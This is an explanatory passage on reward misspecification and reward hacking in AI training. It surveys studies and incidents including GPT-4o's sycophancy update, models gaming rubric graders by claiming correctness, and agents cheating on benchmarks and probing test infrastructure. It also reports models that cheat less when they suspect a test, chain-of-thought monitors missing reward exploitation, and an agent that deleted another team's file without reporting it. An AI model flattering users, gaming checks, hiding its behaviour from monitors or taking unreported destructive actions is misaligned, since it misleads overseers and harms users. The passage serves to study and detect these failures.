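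A better grader can't make up for gaps in the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three leading models compare the medical model's responses from before and after training with the stronger grader. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the responses had become more complete (by 1.07 points) but less accurate (by 0.85), less relevant (by 1.10) and less concise (by 2.91).

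The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the weight in a sample of the criteria was for including something and only 8.6 percent was for correctness or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers didn't retrain with different weights. They also ran each version of the training only once, and no person compared the responses. The judges' preference for the shorter responses is still notable, because language models used as judges often favour longer ones.

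*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests randomly leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one template to satisfy them all. This may make a grader's errors harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that none of the criteria cover.

Models can also gain credit by stating that their responses are correct or meet the criteria, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports. When another language model regraded such responses under instructions not to reward these claims alone, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

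A language model can write criteria that are wrong from the start. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write criteria for questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. One question required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents mentioned no trials of prevention, so the honest answer was that they didn't support any figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote criteria that gave full credit on one item for the answer 0.0 percent, because there were no trials. An answer written to exploit these criteria scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

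Across 150 questions, Qin and colleagues found that such an attack succeeded against 8 to 26 percent of the lists, depending on which model wrote them. They counted an attack as successful if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. These percentages are uncertain because another language model decided which answers were dishonest. When the researchers changed only this final check, the success rate on 45 particularly difficult questions was 33, 67 or 76 percent.

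Some evidence suggests that graders don't have to be very accurate. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used twelve graders of different prices to train small models on medical, legal and financial questions. They measured each grader's agreement with three expensive reference models, which also scored the trained models. The graders that agreed most with the reference models didn't always lead to the best results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, which cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, scored on average only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader in each comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference models, cost $133.20 for the same number of tasks.

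However, very weak graders did harm, and one model that graded its own responses ended up worse than before training. The researchers couldn't afford to train with the reference models, so we don't know how well that would have worked. More importantly, the reference models also used written criteria, so a gap in the criteria wouldn't have shown up in the results. This study and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues could both be right if the number of mistakes a grader makes matters less than how easily training can exploit them.

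### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers often combine several of these signals, so they again have to choose weights. The reward for slides in *CogEvol* is 0.6 times a vision model's score plus 0.4 times a score from layout rules. A slide can therefore lose up to 1.5 points on the layout score for every point it gains on the vision model's score without lowering the reward.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a new signal upset the balance among a model's training rewards. OpenAI's rewards covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its published guidelines, and whether users liked them. For an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that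 something went wrong.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse.

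A new signal can have this effect even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published its weights.

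Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who received the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

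A few testers felt uneasy about a GPT‑4o update that had good results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

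By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results are good.

The fault stayed hidden mainly because people judged the trained system by the same measure that contained it. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test as well. Only the expert testers, who didn't depend on those ratings, noticed that something was wrong.

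The ordering check could have exposed the fault before training. A designer could write an honest and a flattering reply to someone with a bad business plan, score both using all the signals at their new weights, and see which gets the higher total. Checking each signal separately would not have been enough, because the problem came from combining them. A test for sycophancy that didn't rely on users' approval could also have caught the fault after training. Both checks require someone to have sycophancy in mind, as the company already did.

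### The goblins

The reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" style had a much narrower purpose. *Where the goblins came from* explains how OpenAI traced its later models' habit of mentioning goblins to that reward.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be part of the search. Both had become more common, but the numbers didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase was more obvious with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again and found that most of the goblins came from the Nerdy personality. Its shares of goblin mentions (66.7 percent) and of all responses (2.5 percent) allow a comparison of how often the word appeared:

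- Nerdy responses: 66.7/2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3/97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7/0.342 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

This didn't prove that the reward was at fault, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which might have been enough to produce some mentions of goblins. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company examined. If the words had no effect on the reward, one would expect about half. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in scores was.

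The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. OpenAI also reused some of the model's responses as examples for later training. The model learned to imitate those examples, used more creature words, and so supplied more examples containing them.

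OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. The training examples for that model mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

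This fault stayed hidden mainly because people could see its effects without connecting them to the reward. The loophole check would have exposed it much sooner. Someone could have replaced the goblin in a Nerdy response with an ordinary phrase and scored both versions with each reward. OpenAI's eventual comparison was similar, but it used separate responses to the same task, which can differ in many other ways.

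A model can easily learn to use particular words if the grader rewards them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made a grader faulty by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four features on each of two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words after 116 steps and the bonus for self-praise after 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared more often in bad ones. The researchers suggest that training picks up a feature faster if it already tends to accompany success. That might also apply to goblins, if creature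 metaphors were common in the playful answers that OpenAI wanted.

These comparisons are easier once somebody suspects a particular word, but some newer methods search for suspicious features without being told what to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses that a reward model had scored and found six possible biases, which the researchers then used to improve reward models. A sample that small could easily have missed a habit as rare as the goblins were at first. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and it rediscovered known biases about length and formatting. It found nothing significant in one of the six groups of answers it examined, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that group had no such biases or only ones the method couldn't describe.

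## Looking for faults during and after training

Some faults in a reward appear only after an agent has trained on it. If the agent behaves badly, its designers need to know whether the reward encouraged the behaviour or the agent failed to learn something better. More training or a better algorithm may help if the learning went wrong, but either will probably make the behaviour worse if the reward is wrong.

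### Telling a bad reward from poor learning

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which both problems produce the same behaviour. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and should reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. The grid also has two pits, each four steps from the start. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit, and −0.1 for every other step. The run ends at the goal or a pit, and the discount factor is 0.95.

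Students can edit these rewards. If they change the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to either 5 or 20, the trained agent heads for a pit. Jueng repeated both experiments ten times and got this result every time, so you can't tell which of the two values was used by watching the agent.

Comparing returns reveals the fault. On the shortest route to the goal, the agent loses 0.1 seven times and then gains 10, for a discounted return of 6.38. On the way to a pit, it loses 0.1 three times and then receives the pit's reward.

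| Reward for the pit | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit |

The pit becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds 7.774. If the reward is 20, an agent that chooses the pit has learned well, and the fault is in the reward. If it is 5, the agent has failed to learn the best behavior, because it could have earned more at the goal. The pits are closer, and falling into one ends the run, so the agent seldom gets far enough to discover the goal. Jueng admits to first mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

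On a grid this small, a program can use value iteration to find the best policy exactly. It starts by giving every square a value of zero. It then updates each square's value to the highest total available from any move there, where the total is the immediate reward plus 0.95 times the value of the next square. It repeats this until the values stop changing. The best policy always takes the move with the highest total. Value iteration doesn't rely on exploration, so if this policy also goes to the pit, the fault is in the reward.

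The threshold depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. Without discounting, the goal would return 9.3, and the pit would need a reward of more than 9.6 to beat it. If the pit's reward is 9, a perfect learner would therefore still choose the goal without discounting, but would choose the pit with a discount factor of 0.95.

A reward function can be misspecified even if its best policy is right. When the pit's reward is 5, the best policy still goes to the goal, so Jueng blames exploration alone. But this reward function wrongly ranks a fall into the pit, with a return of 4.00, above a 16-step trip to the goal, with a return of 3.56. A beginner that wanders might have to choose between those two, although a perfect learner never would. Better exploration would solve the problem here, but it would be simpler to stop rewarding the pit.

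Value iteration needs a complete model of a small world, so it doesn't work for a car or a chatbot. The loophole check, which compares the return of a bad run with that of a repaired version, can often take its place. In the grid, one eight-step route to the goal earns 6.38, which is enough to show that an agent earning 4.00 hasn't finished learning.

### Keeping a second score

Training increases the reward, so a rising reward curve is weak evidence that the agent is learning the task. Designers also track a separate measure of success at the task, such as, in the grid, the share of runs that reach the goal.

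| Reward | Task metric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent is learning the task, at least so far |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The agent has found another way to earn reward |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | The agent isn't learning, or the reward gives it too little guidance |

These explanations are only a starting point. With a pit reward of 5, the agent's return can climb to about 4 even though none of its runs reach the goal. This looks like reward hacking, but the designers would have to compare the returns of different behaviors to find out that the agent had missed a better one.

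The metric has to stay out of the reward, or training will optimize it too. It also has to be hard to game. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 language models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which a model passes by finding a hidden piece of text. Excluding passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. A developer who used the original pass rate as an independent check would have counted a good deal of cheating as skill.

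### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how faults develop as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulated environments, and chose a "true reward" to represent the real goal in each case. They trained agents on the proxies alone, then scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

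| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
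| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Video game | Surviving without shooting instead of scoring points | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

In the average-speed case, the agent controls cars joining a busy highway. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other traffic a little. Those with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge.

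Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and each has 3 km to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 120 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the others drive at 30 metres per second, so the average speed of the 20 cars rises to 28.5. The 19 cars save 20 seconds each, but if the last one takes an hour to arrive, the average travel time rises to 275 seconds. Average speed and travel time usually improve together, and stop doing so only when an agent discovers that it can leave a car on the ramp.

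The sudden drops are a problem for anyone monitoring training by extrapolating a trend. A team that had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally, with no warning of what a larger network would do. Developers therefore have to measure the task metric again for each more capable agent, even if the reward hasn't changed.

Besides network size, training length and the precision of the agent's actions also affected the true reward. In the video game, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. In traffic, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same.

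Checking beforehand whether the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together would not have been enough to reveal the exploitation. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent and found it positive in most cases, even for agents that were exploiting the proxy. It was generally higher early in training, when a designer would be most likely to check it.

Some of these results also depend on what one accepts as the true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored them by their cost to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger networks used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented. A richer patient, or an insurer with other priorities,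 might prefer the treatment that counts as a failure here.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without access to the true reward. They assumed that people had already checked one agent and found it acceptable, if not excellent. Their detectors measured how much a new agent's choices of action differed from this trusted agent's in the same situations, and treated a large difference as suspicious.

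Researchers often score such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random bad case a higher suspicion score than a random good one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The three detectors scored between 45 and 89 percent across five tasks, and each fell below 60 percent on at least one. The detector that did best on the pandemic task scored 88 percent there but only 57 percent on a traffic task. The samples were small. One task had seven bad agents and three good ones, so its scores were based on 21 pairs.

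This kind of comparison also can't show whether an agent is better or worse than the trusted one, because a much better agent will differ from it too.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model learned from people's ratings is also a proxy, and a language model can be trained too hard on it. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this led a language model to write summaries that people considered worse.

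Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and scored the result with the large one.

One of their two ways of optimising was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. Let d be the distance between the optimised and the original language model, defined as the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The score from the large model followed this curve closely:

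R = d(α − βd)

The numbers α and β depend on the small reward model. The score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at d = α/β. The next table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Score from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 2.98 | 0.76 |
| 20 million | 3.98 | 0.02 |

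The small reward model's own score rises all the way down the table, because choosing from more options can only raise the best score. Reinforcement learning, the second method, gave a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the decline.

The later results of Mahmoud and colleagues fit this pattern, because undeserved credit grew during training with their weak grader but not with the stronger one.

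In ordinary training, developers can see the second curve only by collecting new ratings. They could have people compare a sample of answers from different stages of training, and stop when the newer answers no longer win. This catches only the faults that raters notice. The experiment had a similar limitation. The large model had trained the small ones, so any bias it passed on, such as favoring long answers, would not have appeared as a decline.

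### Detectors that read single runs

A score averaged over many runs can look fine even if a few of them involve cheating, so some detectors examine each run separately. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small detector built from the command-line tasks in Terminal Wrench.

They began with 7,114 runs, each with three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent received the reward, whether it cheated, and whether it had been told to cheat. They trained a neural network to turn the text of a run into a point on a sphere, so that two runs are further apart the more labels they differ on. A simple formula then estimates the probability of cheating from the point's position.

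The detector had an AUROC of 94.7 percent on 690 runs from held-out tasks. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 83 percent of the runs that involved cheating.

The usual alternative is to have a large language model read each run. Belenky and colleagues compared their detector with GPT-5.4 on 442 of the test runs, leaving out runs in which the agent had been told to cheat but didn't. At the same false alarm rate, the detector caught 91 percent of the cheating and GPT-5.4 caught 71 percent. By their rough estimate, the language model costs a cent per run and the detector a ten-thousandth of a cent, so a developer could afford to use the detector on every run during training.

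Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, most of the detector's alarms could be false if cheating is rare. About a third of the test runs involved cheating, so roughly nine in ten alarms would have been correct. If an agent instead cheated in 1 percent of 10,000 runs, the detector would catch 83 of the 100 cases and raise 495 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven would be correct.

The detector also depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. The next table gives its performance with the same share of false alarms.

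| Text available to the detector | Cheating caught |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, commands and their results | 83% |
| Reasoning removed after training the detector | 8.5% |
| Reasoning removed before training the detector | 23% |

The commands alone evidently contain some evidence of cheating, but not much that this detector could use. It often missed cheating that began with ordinary steps such as listing and opening files. It could also be evaded by changing the text it read, so relying on it would be risky where an agent has a reason to hide what it is doing.

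All the cheating in this data came from three models that had been told to cheat. Belenky and colleagues used a version of the runs that already had the instruction removed, and they discarded about a third of the cheating runs because the agents still referred to it. Even so, they had trained the detector partly to recognise whether an agent had received the instruction. We don't know how well it would work on agents that start cheating without being told to, which is the case that matters most during training.

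### When the written reasoning leaves out the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use a second model to monitor it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether the chain of thought would reveal that a model had learned from a bad reward.

They used three tasks, each with a correct reward and a faulty one:

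- In the length task, the prompt sets a word limit. The faulty reward goes to answers that exceed it.
- In the judging task, the model scores two answers that people liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The faulty reward favours a high score for Gemini.
- In the coding task, the faulty reward goes to programs that pass at least one test and fail at least one.

They trained three language models on each reward, with the same prompts. The models trained on the faulty rewards exploited them in 87 percent of their answers on average, compared with 5 percent for the others. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt, the reasoning and a description of the task's purpose, but not the answer. It flagged only 18 percent of the answers that exploited the reward.

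The reasoning mostly discussed what the prompt asked for. In the length task, models wrote about staying within the limit and then produced answers up to three times the limit. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A more capable monitor did somewhat better than a weaker one on length and coding, where the reasoning sometimes contained a long list of topics or a draft of the program. It did no better on judging, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

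The faulty reward depended only on the answer, so training did not push the model to describe that reward in its reasoning. A model can learn to write long answers without writing any text that explains why, in the same way that ChatGPT learned to mention goblins.

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy called reward description training, which doesn't require anyone to know the fault in advance:

1. Train the model as usual, and every ten steps save its answers to 50 prompts together with their rewards.
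2. Pick the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and have another language model write eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. Add each guess to the prompt of the untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train again from the beginning, with this description in half of the prompts. When the program updates the model, it removes the description, so the model learns to produce the same reasoning without it.

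A monitor's score is the share of runs it flagged after training on the faulty reward, multiplied by the share it did not flag after training on the correct one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. The table shows scores averaged over the three language models.

| Task | Exploited the reward, ordinary training | Exploited the reward, with description | Monitor's score, ordinary training | Monitor's score, with description |
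|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor now flagged 85 percent of the answers that exploited the reward, but the models still exploited it 79 percent of the time. False alarms also became more common. In the judging task, the description of the correct reward called for a near tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged this even though a tie was the right answer.

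The descriptions may be more useful than the second round of training. According to one description for the length task, answers earned a high reward by exceeding the word limit. A designer who read that could correct the reward and wouldn't need a model that explains how it exploits the old one. But these faults were obvious because each reward favoured nearly the opposite of what the task required. Five prompts would probably not be enough to reveal a subtler fault, such as a slight preference for goblins.

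The scores with ordinary training also don't show how much the faulty reward damaged the reasoning, because they stayed low while the models learned to exploit the reward, rather than falling from a high level as the paper's title suggests. The low scores didn't depend on the contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on the length task fell from 0.32 to 0.23.

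Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that subtracting reward only when a detector finds cheating can leave undetected cheating in place.

### Tests of finished models

People outside the company that trained a model usually can't see its rewards or its training runs, but they can test how it behaves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

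*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them. An agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished its task without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from the tracker and Faisal's article.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
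| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and the bottom are far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

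The test can't establish that the models at the top had better rewards, partly because the rates depend so much on the scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a November 2026 post by peralice, reports results from a different benchmark that is still in development. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on that benchmark and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although Gray Swan gives them the same rate.

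A model may also behave differently when it has reason to think it is being tested. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is real, a test that a model recognises will underestimate how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

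Instructions can lower the rate of cheating too. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, and added explicit prohibitions and a threat of failure, the rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although the rewards that had trained the models were unchanged. Four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

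Somebody also has to recognise the cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for it in cybersecurity tests and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly says its counts reflect what its review tool detected and are not definite statements about any model. Peralice at first mistook several of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

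Even an accurate rate would cover only the kinds of behaviour in the scenarios. A reward that favours flattery or creature metaphors could produce an agent that never tampers with a test, so scenarios about tampering would not reveal the fault. Gray Swan measures sycophancy separately, partly for this reason.

A reward may also contain a fault that only a more capable model would exploit, as in the traffic simulation. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often.

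A high rate doesn't identify the cause either. The model might have learned to cheat from a faulty reward, or learned the wrong lesson from a sound one, like the agent that ran past the coin. Only the developer can find out which, because that requires applying the loophole check with the reward that trained the model.

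## Whether anyone can verify that a measure tracks the goal

The loophole check can show that a reward encourages some behaviour, but somebody must already know that the behaviour is bad. The other checks also rely on something outside the reward, such as a task metric, a person's ranking or a larger reward model. Somebody chose each of these measures too, and each may differ from the goal in its own way. Checking one of them requires a better measure, which may also differ from the goal.

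Two studies of reward hacking used the same insulin simulator with different true rewards. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the faulty proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) made health the true reward and used a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that counts as reward hacking in one paper could therefore count as a success in the other, and running more simulations would not settle which paper chose the right goal.

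In practice, people check one measure against another until they reach one they are willing to trust. This can be reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that medical costs were a poor measure of need because medical records, despite their gaps, were a better one. The reliability of their check still depended on the quality of those records.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Developers can't avoid the problem by studying the training data more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for language models that learn from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones.

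Suppose the verifier accepts two different answers to a question, A and B, and only one is correct. The training record contains the prompts, the answers, the verdicts and every change to the model. This record would be the same whether A, B or both were correct, because the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1. A program that reads only this record therefore can't tell which answer is wrong, or whether either is.

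Such a program also can't be sure of correcting the training. An update that makes B rarer without making A rarer is an improvement if A is correct, but does damage if B is correct. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help.

The cheating detectors described earlier don't contradict this, because they rely on outside knowledge, such as labelled examples of cheating. Moya and colleagues suggest audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of the accepted answers are correct. They use the results to adjust the training, and prove that this makes wrong answers rarer and correct ones more common if the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's errors. In their experiment with a language model, the reward from the verifier rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the decline. The method still needs an auditor who can recognise a correct answer.

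### When a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can be optimised without any risk. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

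Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two, although the owner prefers two clean rooms. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, there is no such conflict. Leaving out the kitchen is then safe because a clean kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

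A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy correctly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, since 2.5 is more than 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it still ranks the other two rooms above the kitchen when they are worth less.

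All this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable. One robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

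The reason is easier to see if each policy is a point on a map, positioned by how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so under any given reward, return rises across the map at a constant slope. Two rewards agree about every policy if their slopes point in exactly the same direction. If the directions differ even slightly, some step raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, and even a small area of the map has room for that step. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic therefore doesn't remove the disagreement.

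If the robot has a finite list of policies, there is usually an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition for this result by adding that the policies must not all lie on one line of the map. Two policies always lie on a line, and a proxy that prefers one of them must either agree with the true reward or contradict it. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, people can't recognise it without knowing the true reward.

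These results are less alarming given how broadly they define hackability. A pair of rewards is hackable if a bad change of policy exists, even if training would never find it. It is also hackable if the proxy gives too little reward to a very good outcome. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would ignore this. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment, which requires its own measure of success.

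### Different goals that fit the same data

More data from people doesn't always identify the goal either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after a program has seen unlimited data of a given kind. A reward is partially identifiable if the data rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one.

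This ambiguity is often harmless. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes a reward without changing the best policy, so it doesn't matter if we can't detect the change from the data. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent uses the learned reward in a new environment.

Suppose a delivery robot learns from an expert who crosses an icy yard and slips half the time. The expert's choices show that crossing is worth 1 on average, but not how much of that comes from staying upright and how much from slipping. The table gives three rewards that would lead to the same choices, and the average value of crossing under each on a colder day, when the robot would slip nine times out of ten.

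| Reward for staying upright | Reward for slipping | Average in training | Average on the colder day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −8 | 1 | −6.2 |
| −8 | 10 | 1 | 8.2 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of different outcomes change between training and use, the learned reward could have any average value and still fit the demonstrations.

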